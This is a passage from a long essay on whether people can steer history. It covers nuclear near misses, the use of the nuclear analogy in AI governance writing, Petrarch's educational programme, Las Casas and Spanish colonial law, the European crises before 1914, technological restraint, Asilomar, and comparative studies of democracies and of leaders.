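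The number of nuclear weapons in the world had already started to rise for the first time since the Cold War, according to *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (Glaser, 2025). Totals that include retired warheads can still fall if governments dismantle old warheads faster than they add new ones. China, which New START never covered, accounts for much of the growth.

### Dangers that had to be avoided every time

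A failed attempt at restraint usually leaves people free to try again. Attempts to agree on a test ban failed through most of the 1950s and succeeded in 1963. Avoiding nuclear war is different. As with any danger that people must avoid every time, one failure can undo all the earlier successes.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that nobody would start a war with so few and reported a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for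 missile launches.

It is hard to say how close either event came to causing war. Surviving accounts of the submarine incident disagree, and Petrov's superiors would have had other evidence to consider before launching anything. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later judged it small. Tetlock and Lebow's experiments on the same crisis are another reason to treat such estimates with caution.

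The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949 is only weak evidence about whether the risk has been 0.1% or 1% a year. The chance of getting through those 77 years without a war would be about 93% at the lower risk and about 46% at the higher, so survival is only about twice as likely at the lower risk. It does count heavily against a risk of 10% a year.

People used the time between crises to make the next one safer. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, after finding during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October that messages could take hours. The United States also put electronic locks on nuclear weapons. These are good examples of learning by small steps, but the steps were possible only because the earlier crises had ended well.

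Ord finds a similar difficulty in the wartime check on whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists correctly concluded in 1942 that it would not, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because secrecy prevented any outside review and they wanted the bomb to work. Their successors at Los Alamos spent longer on a calculation for a hydrogen bomb and still got it wrong. They assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion, and the bomb exceeded its predicted force when it was tested in 1954.

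### The nuclear analogy in writing on AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI. The works cover the early years of the bomb, competition between states, international agreements and safety rules within countries.

Several writers conclude from the Baruch plan that a rival will not accept a scheme that preserves one country's lead. Others see it as a precedent for bold proposals, because governments seriously discussed giving up control of a decisive weapon. One group wants to revive the idea of international control for AI. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They don't expect a similar agreement on AI until the major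 powers share an understanding of what would make it stable.

The writers disagree most about secrecy, inspection and institutions. Grace finds that Szilard's secrecy had limited or ambiguous success. Ord stresses that Soviet spies got the secrets anyway. He infers that AI developers cannot plan to build a powerful system first and then use their lead to make it safe, because rivals would be close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe worry more that secrecy damages trust and stops officials from thinking clearly.

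Many proposals for governing AI would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants. Critics reply that software is much harder to count than uranium and that private companies build most AI. Mauricio Baker thinks inspections could work if they concentrated on the advanced chips that AI requires. Others agree that controlling chips is useful but point out that chips give off no radiation to detect and that anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

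Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where nuclear weapons and AI differ, because it provides concepts, warnings and a wider range of options. This argument has some merit, but it makes the analogy very hard to fault, since a nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether or not it would work for AI. The review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it gives little evidence of how many scholars think the comparison is a poor guide. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

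## Case histories of failure: Petrarch, Spanish America and the crises before 1914

Governments with nuclear weapons have so far come through every crisis without a nuclear war. The governments of Europe had a similar record before 1914. They settled four serious crises between 1905 and 1913 without a general war, but failed to settle the next one in 1914.

Two earlier failures took longer to become clear. In the fourteenth century, the Italian poet and scholar Petrarch proposed a way to produce better rulers. Rich and powerful people adopted it, but the rulers got no better. In the sixteenth century, Spanish friars persuaded their kings to pass many laws protecting the indigenous peoples of America, but most colonists carried on much as before. These failures were hand-picked, so they show several ways people waste their chances but not how often they do.

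### Petrarch and the education of princes

Petrarch survived the Black Death of the 1340s, but many of his friends did not. Two surviving friends set out to visit him, but bandits attacked them on the way and killed one. At the time, mercenaries were plundering Italy and leading families were fighting each other in the streets. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, Palmer says that Petrarch blamed selfish rulers who cared more about their families' honour than about the cities they governed.

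Petrarch found better examples in Roman history. Brutus, one of the first consuls of the Roman Republic, had his sons executed for plotting against it. Palmer contrasts him with Lord Montague in *Romeo and Juliet*, who wants his son to get away with a killing. Petrarch thought that if Italy's future rulers read what the young Cicero had read, they might learn to behave like the best of the Romans. Somebody first had to find the books, many of which had been out of circulation for centuries.

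Petrarch's followers found ancient texts by searching libraries north of the Alps and buying manuscripts in Constantinople. Patrons paid for new libraries and for tutors who knew Latin and Greek, and within a few generations many princes grew up reading Cicero and Plato.

Those who paid for all this often had their own motives. Many Italian rulers had recently seized power, and their subjects considered them illegitimate. Roman architecture and displays of the virtues made them look more respectable. The Medici of Florence were bankers without noble blood, so they had even more to gain. Palmer imagines a French ambassador who calls on Cosimo de' Medici expecting an upstart merchant. He finds bronze statues as lifelike as ancient ones, scholars speaking Greek, and Cosimo's ten-year-old grandson reciting a poem about the three parts of the soul. The ambassador might well go home and recommend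 an alliance instead of an invasion. Petrarch's programme probably spread as fast as it did because rulers could adopt its libraries without having to govern unselfishly.

Cesare Borgia had Latin, Greek and Plato as a boy and grew up to be one of the most ruthless commanders in Italy. From 1494 foreign armies fought over the country for decades, and these wars were more destructive than those Petrarch had known. Palmer puts this down to bigger cannon and to the concentration of wealth, which paid for more mercenaries. On that account the new education did not cause the destruction but failed to prevent it. (The wars might have been worse still without it, but there is no comparison group of princes who never read Cicero.)

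Niccolò Machiavelli, who had received this education and loved it, concluded that the plan was flawed because reading about good rulers does not make people rule well. He had watched Guidobaldo da Montefeltro, a model pupil, lose his city while much worse men succeeded. He suggested using history as a collection of cases instead. A commander could, for example, compare five battles fought beside rivers and see which decisions had worked.

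This was a sensible correction, of the kind Popper and Lindblom hoped for, but it came about a century and a half after Petrarch's proposal. Each trial of the plan required raising a prince and seeing how he governed. Petrarch died long before the results could be known, and most teachers went on as before for decades after Machiavelli wrote.

The libraries turned out to be useful for a different purpose, medicine. In 1417 the book hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a poem by Lucretius, who had argued that everything is made of atoms. Palmer, who has studied the poem's readers, reckons that about two dozen people could then have understood it. By 1600, thirty editions had brought it within reach of some 30,000, as successive printings made books cheaper and added notes for less expert readers. Medical students among them wondered whether tiny particles might cause disease. Palmer traces this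 idea through Francis Bacon and Galileo to inoculation, germ theory and, eventually, a treatment for the plague that had killed Petrarch's friends. Doctors had reliable drugs against it by the 1940s, some six hundred years after the Black Death.

Patel concludes that it is very hard to shape history in the particular way one wants. He is thinking of people who hope to make AI go well, and he says nobody has a good record of making a huge change go their way. Palmer replies that "go my way" and "go well" are different. Petrarch expected the ancient philosophers to agree with Christianity, and they didn't even agree with each other. He thought only a tiny elite could govern, so democracy would horrify him. But Palmer thinks he would weep for joy if he could see that doctors now cure the plague.

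Patel's "nobody" is too strong. The campaigners against the British slave trade got roughly what they asked for, and so did the negotiators who protected the ozone layer. But both groups asked for something much narrower than better rulers, and could tell within a few years whether they were getting it.

Palmer's reply is more comforting than it should be, because a good result that nobody foresaw doesn't help reformers choose what to do next. Whether things "went well" also depends on when we judge them. The science that led to antibiotics also led to nuclear weapons, and during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 it might have seemed likely to end in disaster. It is also unclear how much Petrarch was responsible for the scientific revolution. Patel points out that there are perhaps twenty other explanations, including Joseph Henrich's theory that the Church weakened the old kinship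 networks and so made room for guilds and other places to exchange ideas. Palmer accepts that such changes mattered too.

Petrarch's programme therefore fails the fourth question. People used the opening they had and changed the education of Europe's rulers for centuries, but this did not produce the better government they wanted.

Some Florentines failed more obviously than Petrarch but came closer to what they wanted. They had long defended their republic, and when it finally fell to Medici dukes, Palmer argues, the dukes had to be careful with them. Duke Cosimo I built a covered walkway across the city to avoid assassins, and his builders demolished whatever was in the way. But when the Mannelli family refused to let them cut down its old tower, they built the walkway around it. The dukes of nearby Ferrara feared nobody, and they kidnapped musicians they liked. Comparing two cities doesn't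 prove much, but unlike Petrarch, the Florentines were there year after year to make trouble if the duke went too far.

### Laws for Spanish America

Spanish colonists in the Caribbean relied on the *encomienda*, a royal grant that gave a colonist the labour of a group of indigenous people. The holder, or encomendero, had a duty to protect the workers and teach them Christianity, but many worked them to death in gold mines.

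On the last Sunday before Christmas 1511, the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos preached against this in Santo Domingo, on Hispaniola. He told a congregation of leading colonists that they were living in mortal sin, and asked whether the people they exploited were not human beings. Las Casas writes in *History of the Indies* that the friars had written the sermon together and signed it. The colonists demanded a retraction, but the following Sunday Montesinos repeated his accusations.

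King Ferdinand at first took the colonists' side. According to AETH, an association for Hispanic theological education, the head of the Dominican province forbade the friars, at Ferdinand's request, to speak on the subject, on pain of excommunication. The friars kept fairly quiet but went on refusing communion to encomenderos who would not repent. Montesinos went to Spain and put the case to the king, who called a meeting of theologians and lawyers. They drew up the Laws of Burgos, which Ferdinand issued in December 1512, barely a year after the sermon. British abolitionists later waited twenty years for a comparable success.

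The new laws required encomenderos to house and feed their workers, forbade them to beat anyone, and gave miners forty days' rest after five months' work. But they also kept the encomienda and required a third of the workers to go to the mines. Inspectors were to visit twice a year. The colonial authorities would choose them from the longest-established settlers and reward them with extra indigenous workers, which gave them a stake in the system they were inspecting.

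Bartolomé de las Casas, the most persistent reformer, first came to the Caribbean in 1502 and later held an encomienda in Cuba, although he was a priest. *Thoughts on Bartolomé de Las Casas OP* describes how a visit by three Dominicans made him doubt the system. In 1514, while preparing a sermon, he came across a biblical verse condemning sacrifices made from unjust gains. He gave up his workers and spent much of the next fifty years arguing the case of the indigenous peoples, often at court.

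Few reformers have had access to power as good as Las Casas had. He spoke to King Ferdinand shortly before the king's death, and in 1516 the regent, Cardinal Cisneros, gave him the title of protector of the Indians. Cisneros also sent three friars to reform Hispaniola, but they left most of the encomiendas alone.

Las Casas then tried to show that Spaniards could settle peacefully. In 1520 the new king, Charles, granted him part of the Venezuelan coast for a colony of farmers and missionaries. Before he arrived, Spanish slave raids had provoked attacks on the local missions, and the authorities in Santo Domingo had sent soldiers to take revenge. Most of his farmers deserted. Early in 1522, while he was away asking for help, local people attacked the settlement and killed several of the people he had left there. The attackers had no particular reason to believe that these Spaniards were different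 from the raiders and soldiers. Las Casas became a Dominican and stayed away from court politics for years.

He returned to it with great success. In November 1542 Charles issued the New Laws, which banned further enslavement of indigenous people and any new grants of encomienda. Officials and churchmen had to give up the encomiendas they held, and other grants would return to the crown when the holder died. This would have ended the system within a generation or so. The king acted only partly from conscience. McCrea explains in *Tentative Testimonies* that the laws were also an attempt to limit the power of large landowners, and a king had good reason not to want a new hereditary nobility across an ocean.

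Colonists in some places contested the laws, and others ignored them, according to Milestone Documents' *A Brief Account of the Destruction of the Indies*. In Mexico, the official sent to enforce them thought it wiser to suspend the most unpopular parts. Spanish administrators had a phrase for this, "I obey but do not comply", which let them acknowledge the king's authority while appealing against his order.

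The viceroy of Peru, Blasco Núñez Vela, insisted on enforcing the laws, and the encomenderos rose in revolt under Gonzalo Pizarro, whose half-brother had conquered the country. In October 1545, less than three years after issuing the laws, Charles repealed the clause that stopped heirs from inheriting encomiendas. The rebels killed the viceroy in battle three months later. The repeal and an offer of pardons helped the king's next envoy defeat Pizarro in 1548 and hold Peru for the crown, but the encomenderos kept their workers.

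Las Casas also failed when he tried to enforce the rules himself. He arrived in southern Mexico as Bishop of Chiapas in 1545 and told his priests to refuse absolution to anyone who held slaves. The colonists were furious, and by 1547 he was back in Spain.

In 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests until a panel of scholars and officials had considered whether they were just. The panel met at Valladolid, where Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that indigenous peoples were naturally fit to be ruled by others, and that their practice of human sacrifice justified war against them. Las Casas answered that they were fully rational and that Christians could convert them only by persuasion. The panel never announced a decision. In 1573, seven years after Las Casas died, Philip II's ordinances dropped the word "conquest" and told explorers to win people over by peaceful means. By then Spain had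 long since conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. In the same year, the viceroy of Peru organised a system of forced labour that lasted until 1812. It required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their men to the mines.

Judged by the laws it won, this campaign is one of the most successful in history, but it mostly fails the third question because it changed so little in the lives of the people it was meant to help. There were important exceptions. Officials freed several thousand enslaved people in Mexico and Central America around 1550, and MyHistorian's *New Laws* is right that the laws established indigenous people as free subjects of the crown, a status some communities later relied on in court.

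The laws kept failing for the same few reasons. A complaint from Peru could take more than a year to get a reply from the king. The officials enforcing the laws often held encomiendas, or had to live among people who did. The king wanted his subjects treated decently, but he also wanted silver and needed the colonists to hold the country for him. Another conversation with the king could produce another law, but not remove these obstacles. The British Act of 1807 was much easier to enforce, since a customs officer could see whether a ship in Liverpool was fitting out for a slaving voyage, while Las Casas was asking the crown to supervise thousands of employers every day.

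It is hard to say how many lives better enforcement could have saved. The historian Delgado Cervera notes that even the population of the Caribbean in 1492 is disputed. For Hispaniola alone, estimates run from tens of thousands to 8 million, and Las Casas thought there had been more than 3 million. A count made in 1514, to share out workers, found about 26,000. That would be a loss of about three-quarters if the island began with 100,000 people, or more than 99% if it began with 3 million. Smallpox did not reach the island until late 1518, so it cannot explain this early collapse, though other diseases may have contributed. On the mainland, epidemics, which no law could have stopped, probably killed many more people than overwork did.

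Las Casas also did harm. In 1516 and again in 1518, he suggested that colonists could spare the islanders by importing enslaved Africans. That year Charles licensed the shipment of 4,000 people. Las Casas can hardly have been decisive, since the trade already existed and the colonists wanted more of it. He later learned how the Portuguese had captured the Africans they sold. He condemned the trade as unjust and wrote that he was not sure his ignorance and good intentions would excuse him before God. Hardly anyone read this at the time, because the book was not printed until 1875.

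### Four settled crises and July 1914

By 1907 Europe's great powers had drifted into two groups. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary and, less reliably, Italy. France was allied with Russia, and Britain had an understanding with both. Few of the ministers who ran these countries were idealists, but most preferred peace if the terms were tolerable, and four times they agreed on such terms. The table is based on 1914-1918-online's *The Way to War*, by the historian Samuel Williamson.

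| Crisis | How it ended | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco, 1905–06 | A conference gave France some control over policing | Secret talks between the British and French armies |
| Bosnia, 1908–09 | Russia, threatened by Germany, told Serbia to accept Austria's annexation | The end of Austrian and Russian cooperation in the Balkans |
| Morocco, 1911 | Germany gave way in return for land in the French Congo | More detailed British war plans and a larger German army |
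| Balkan Wars, 1912–13 | The powers created Albania, and Austria and Russia reduced their forces | A Serbia twice its former size |

Some historians think each settlement made the next one harder, partly because the loser remembered it. *The Rhyme of History* (MacMillan, 2013) recounts that Tsar Nicholas II wrote to his mother in 1909 that Germany had behaved brutally and "we won't forget it". Kaiser Wilhelm II had backed away from war in earlier crises and knew that some of his officers called him Wilhelm the Timid. In July 1914 he repeatedly told a friend, "This time I shall not give in." Officials in St Petersburg were using much the same words. A government can usually back down once without serious harm, but in 1914 several governments believed they had already done so.

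The winners also learned the wrong lesson. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum to leave territory that the powers had assigned to Albania, and Serbia left. Williamson thinks this persuaded Vienna that threats worked, a belief that dominated its policy in the summer of 1914.

Each crisis gave the generals a reason to ask for more men. Germany had 890,000 men on active duty by 1914, and France and Russia had responded by adding a million between them. Russia then planned to enlarge its army by another 40% by 1917. German leaders concluded that after 1917 they could no longer be confident of winning a two-front war, according to the political scientist Jack Levy in Levy, Mulligan and colleagues (2014), *Beginning the Great War*. Waiting therefore began to look dangerous to anyone in Berlin who thought war was coming anyway.

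The French socialist Jean Jaurès observed on the eve of the war that Europe had come through so many crises that it "has almost ceased to believe in the threat". *Was World War I Inevitable?* (MacMillan, 2014) describes the same complacency among the leaders, who had managed crises before and assumed they would manage this one.

Other historians find this account too neat. *An Improbable War?* (Afflerbach and Stevenson, 2007) takes its title from the question of whether the war was improbable, and several facts suggest that it was. By 1914 the European great powers had gone more than forty years without fighting each other, which Levy calls their longest peace in at least four centuries. Governments were sending more of their disputes to arbitration. Britain had clearly won the naval race with Germany, relations between the two had improved, and ships from both navies were together at a regatta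 in Kiel just before the assassination in Sarajevo.

Investors seem to have been calm too. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Political risk and the international bond market*, found that political events moved London bond prices much less after 1880 than before, and that investors apparently did not anticipate the First World War. Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) disagree, and think the conflicts in Africa and the Balkans did lead investors to start expecting major wars. Even if Ferguson is right, calm prices show only what investors believed. Like everyone else, they may have become complacent after seeing earlier crises settled peacefully.

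The diplomatic historian Thomas Otte, writing in the discussion with Levy and colleagues, objects to treating the years before 1914 as a sequence of crises leading to war. He regards crises as a normal part of power politics, as they are in a market economy, and thinks the powers had fairly robust habits for settling them. In his view, the two Moroccan crises were aftereffects of the scramble for Africa, and the powers settled them as colonial disputes.

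John Röhl, a biographer of the Kaiser, answers that historians overrate this system's stability because they underestimate how close it came to breaking down in 1912. That November Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary if an attack on Serbia led to war with Russia. In early December Britain warned Berlin that it was unlikely to stand aside. On 8 December the Kaiser met his generals and admirals, Germany withdrew its promise, and Austria-Hungary did not attack. Röhl believes that German leaders merely postponed the war until they were better prepared. Otte points out that the chancellor was not at the meeting and mocked it, and that no systematic preparation for war followed. He thinks Germany blundered in 1914 because it had no plan.

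On either reading, a clear British warning seems to have helped keep the peace in 1912. Yet in 1914 many German leaders still hoped that Britain would stay out or come in too late to save France. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey was not sure his Cabinet would support him, so he could not easily repeat the warning early enough for it to work.

The argument about exhausted compromises is most convincing for the Balkans. Verso Books' *Prudence vs Recklessness* notes that the main colonial rivals ended up on the same side, and that the most critical danger was the rivalry between Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia. These three governments confronted each other over the Balkans in 1909, 1912–13 and 1914, so each one's memory of the last confrontation mattered. The quarrels over Morocco fit the argument less well, although they brought Britain and France closer together.

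Williamson gives three reasons why the Bosnian crisis ended peacefully in 1909: Russia was still weak after losing a war to Japan, its friends gave it only token support, and both the Austrian foreign minister and Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne, opposed war. Over the next five years, Russia gradually recovered and France came to back it firmly. Then the assassins in Sarajevo suddenly removed the archduke, who might have argued for restraint again.

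Nobody at the time could have told from the record of peace alone which view was right. Suppose that every crisis carries a 10% risk of general war. The chance of surviving four in a row is then

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

Now suppose that each settlement uses up some of the room for compromise, so that the risk starts at 4% and doubles every time. The chance of surviving the first four is

0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.68 ≈ 50%.

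These figures are invented. Four peaceful settlements would be unsurprising in either case, but the fifth crisis would carry a 10% risk of war in the first case and a 64% risk in the second. A minister could have told the cases apart only by looking at how each settlement had affected the loser, the alliances and the armies.

Leaders still had chances to prevent war in July 1914. Nearly four weeks passed between the assassination on 28 June and Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, which Vienna had drafted so that Serbia could not accept every demand. On 26 July Grey proposed a conference much like the one that had kept the peace in 1912–13, but Germany refused. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply and decided there was no longer any reason for war. He suggested that Austria stop at Belgrade, but his chancellor passed this on late and in a weaker form, and Austria declared war the same day.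 MacMillan thinks peace was possible until very late in the month.

The settlements of 1905 to 1913 fail the fourth question because each changed the outcome of its crisis but the peace did not last. The efforts of July 1914 fail the third question.

Socialists had another possible way to stop the war, a general strike, but they never used it. Their parties had discussed one for years, and it could have stopped the trains and kept reservists at home. MacMillan reports that the French army expected a fifth of its reservists to refuse the call. But the parties had never firmly committed to striking. A nationalist shot Jaurès dead in a Paris café on 31 July, and when France mobilised the next day, nearly all the reservists turned up.

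## Studies that compare many cases

The histories of abolition, leaded petrol and July 1914 can't show whether the reformers who won did anything that those who lost did not. Comparing many cases can show this, but only if researchers include the failures.

Suppose somebody studies 20 reform campaigns that succeeded and finds that 16 of them kept going for more than ten years. Persistence looks like the secret of success. Now suppose that another 180 campaigns failed, and that 144 of those had also kept going for more than ten years. One in ten of the persistent campaigns succeeded, but so did one in ten of the others, so persistence made no difference. Nobody could have learned this from the successes alone. (The figures are invented.)

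### Technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or possible harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated and about a dozen more that still need investigating.

One of the three is geoengineering, deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year and cost about a thousandth as much. No government has deployed it, and opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has held back even small experiments. The second is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and safety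 rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first one for Covid-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young. Scientists can also use that influence to end restraint, so people who want a technology to stay unbuilt have to keep persuading others. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke an informal taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of geoengineering papers had grown more than twentyfold.

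AI Impacts chose its cases because somebody held back, so the cases cannot show how often people do. It is also unclear how tempted anyone was, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt its own conclusion. For example, a vaccine two months earlier would have been worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer might have earned little extra from it.

Nuclear power also shows that successful steering can turn out badly. Its opponents wanted to protect people from accidents and radiation, and in several countries they got the policies they asked for. The group estimates that countries that held back lost thousands of lives a year because they burned more coal and other polluting fuels. If the estimate is roughly right, the campaigners changed the outcome for decades and made the public less safe.

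The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected a much longer list. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) covers strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including many that seemed inevitable at the time. Governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect its radio communications, then dropped the project. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

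Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember failures of arms control better than weapons that were never built. This is a useful correction, but much of the list has little to do with good intentions. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Bureaucratic infighting delayed Soviet missiles. Maas attributes only a few cases to concern about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure.

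Some of the explanations are doubtful too. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The electric cars' short range seems at least as likely a reason. Maas later listed about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more analysis. Even a perfect list would not show how often people pass up a tempting technology, because nobody has counted the ones they went ahead and built.

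### Asilomar and the early internet

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Michael Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had handled them, but also because they differ so much from one another.

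The best-known success among them is the Asilomar conference. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer, and several leading scientists stopped their own experiments. They asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice. A small committee proposed that researchers everywhere halt certain experiments until they understood the risks better, and universities and companies complied.

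About 140 people then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, officials and journalists came too. They agreed that the work should resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. American officials soon turned these recommendations into guidelines, which they later relaxed as the work proved less hazardous than feared.

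For Asilomar, the answer to the first two questions is clearly yes. The scientists had a chance to act and took it within a few years of the discovery. They also achieved their goal of continuing the research safely. It is harder to say whether they prevented any harm, because if the experiments were never very dangerous, the outcome might have been much the same without the conference.

The 1974 moratorium also succeeded where Szilard's 1939 pact had failed, although both relied on scientists restraining themselves. Biologists who paused lost some time and perhaps some credit, while Szilard was asking physicists to keep quiet indefinitely.

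Biologists had less success when a similar problem returned. By 2013 they had a precise gene-editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, and in 2015 some of them called for a halt to its use on embryos that would become children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison for three years. Other researchers had known about the project and had not stopped it. Some scientists then called for a global moratorium, but prominent colleagues opposed it. Biologists now disagreed about ethics as well as safety, and their experience of agreeing about escaped bacteria did not help much with the ethical questions.

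Vermeer concludes that control works best when people keep agreeing about the rules, when officials can monitor something physical, and when government works with the private sector. Encryption lacked most of these conditions. Around 1979 the US National Security Agency persuaded researchers to accept a limited review of their work. Over the next two decades banks, shops and hospitals began to need strong encryption, while the government kept restricting its export. Agreement about the rules collapsed, and officials largely dismantled the controls after a critical report in 1996. Some products still contained the deliberately weak encryption that the rules had encouraged, and in 2023 security researchers found related flaws in radios used by emergency services.

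The study's main weakness is its definition of failure. Vermeer counts an episode as a failure of governance if people broke existing controls and the result was widely considered bad. That covers the gene-edited babies but would leave out leaded petrol in 1926, because the American government imposed no lasting control for anyone to break. Omitting such cases will make governance look more successful than it was.

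Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) chose their cases by a different rule in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on AI. They studied the internet, tobacco and energy at critical junctures when they thought regulation could have changed the result. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the machines on the network, spread out of control and disabled or slowed 5% to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted the student, but the underlying weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial, and by then they were very hard to remove.

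Bommasani and colleagues infer that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely". Their evidence shows that windows can close, but they selected moments when regulation could have made a difference, so they were bound to find that early windows matter. A fair test would also include early rules that were useless or harmful and late ones that worked well. They mention seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as successes, but much more briefly than their other cases.

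Vermeer and the California group also draw nearly opposite lessons from the internet. Vermeer thinks its early development may be close to the best case for cooperation between government and private groups, because officials paid for the research and then left engineers free to experiment. The California group sees the same years as a missed opportunity to build in security. Both can be right, since Vermeer is judging innovation and the California group is judging safety. But because they disagree about which outcome people should have wanted, their studies can hardly settle how many chances those people missed.

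### Democracies that survived and democracies that fell

In *Defending democracy* (2001), Giovanni Capoccia selected his cases more carefully. He asked whether politicians between the world wars could save a democracy from strong extremist parties, or whether its fate depended on older social conditions. He ranked Germany and ten European democracies that survived by the largest share of seats that extremists ever held in the main chamber of parliament. He then compared Italy and Germany with the three survivors that had faced the strongest challenge: Czechoslovakia and Finland, where extremists had held about a third of the seats, and Belgium, where they had held just under a quarter.

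Choosing democracies that survived a serious threat is a good way to look for near misses, because we can learn little about defence from those that never faced one. Capoccia found that much depended on "border parties", his term for the democratic parties closest to the extremists. They were losing voters to the extremists and could either help isolate them or seek an alliance with them. Heads of state also mattered.

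| Country | What the border parties did | What the head of state did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1929–32 | The Agrarians turned against the far-right Lapua Movement in 1931 | President Svinhufvud used emergency powers against its armed revolt | Democracy survived |
| Czechoslovakia, 1933–38 | Some Agrarians wanted an alliance with the Sudeten German party, but others blocked it | President Beneš courted moderate Germans | Democracy survived until Germany broke up the country |
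| Belgium, 1936–39 | The Catholic Party kept out of an alliance with the Rexists | King Leopold III pressed the main parties to form a government | Democracy survived |
| Italy, 1919–25 | Many Liberals and Conservatives allied with the Fascists | King Victor Emmanuel III refused to declare a state of siege, then appointed Mussolini | Democracy fell |
| Germany, 1928–33 | The National Conservatives moved to the far right | President Hindenburg let cabinets govern by decree | Democracy fell |

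In Italy and Germany, the politicians who allied with the extremists mostly expected to be the senior partners. Plans for similar alliances circulated in the countries where democracy survived, but other politicians defeated them. In Finland, the Lapua Movement forced parliament to pass harsh laws against the Communists, and the president then used those laws against Lapua.

This is some of the best comparative evidence that people can use an opportunity to change a large outcome. It also shows that such opportunities can end. In 1930 German parties could still have rebuilt a democratic coalition, though this was getting harder, but after 1932 they no longer had enough seats.

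But five cases are too few to rule out other explanations. By November 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in the German parliament, a far worse position than any of the three surviving democracies faced. Causation could also run the other way, since a nervous conservative party will find it easier to oppose extremists who look likely to lose. Italy, however, suggests that seat counts didn't decide everything, because the Fascists held fewer than a tenth of the seats when Mussolini took office in 1922.

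### Whether leaders matter

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken looked for cases in which a change of leader depended on chance, since nobody can rerun 1932 with a different German president. Whether an assassin kills a leader often depends on accidents of timing or place. In November 1939, for example, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. Countries where an attempt succeeded should therefore resemble those where one failed in other respects.

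*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) covers 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. A country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived, and on average the change lasted. The deaths of democratic leaders made little difference (History News Network, *Harvard economist says assassinations have little effect in democracies*).

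Their earlier paper, *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident after the Second World War. Countries' economic growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain, again mainly in autocracies. A typical difference in quality between one leader and the next changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

So individuals can change what happens to a whole country, which is evidence against the view that structure decides nearly everything. But the studies don't show that individuals can steer the change. A sudden death changes who holds power without anyone choosing what follows, and the growth figures include leaders who did great damage. An effect of 13 points also means that most assassinations did not cause a move towards democracy. And the people whose deaths made a difference were rulers with few checks on their power,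 which well-intentioned reformers rarely are.

### How far the past reaches

Other economists have studied how long the effects of old events last. Melissa Dell (2010) examined the Peruvian communities that had to send men to the mines until 1812, and estimated that households there were still about 25% poorer in the early twenty-first century than those just across the old boundary. Other studies connect medieval massacres of Jews with later support for the Nazis, and the slave trade with poverty in Africa today.

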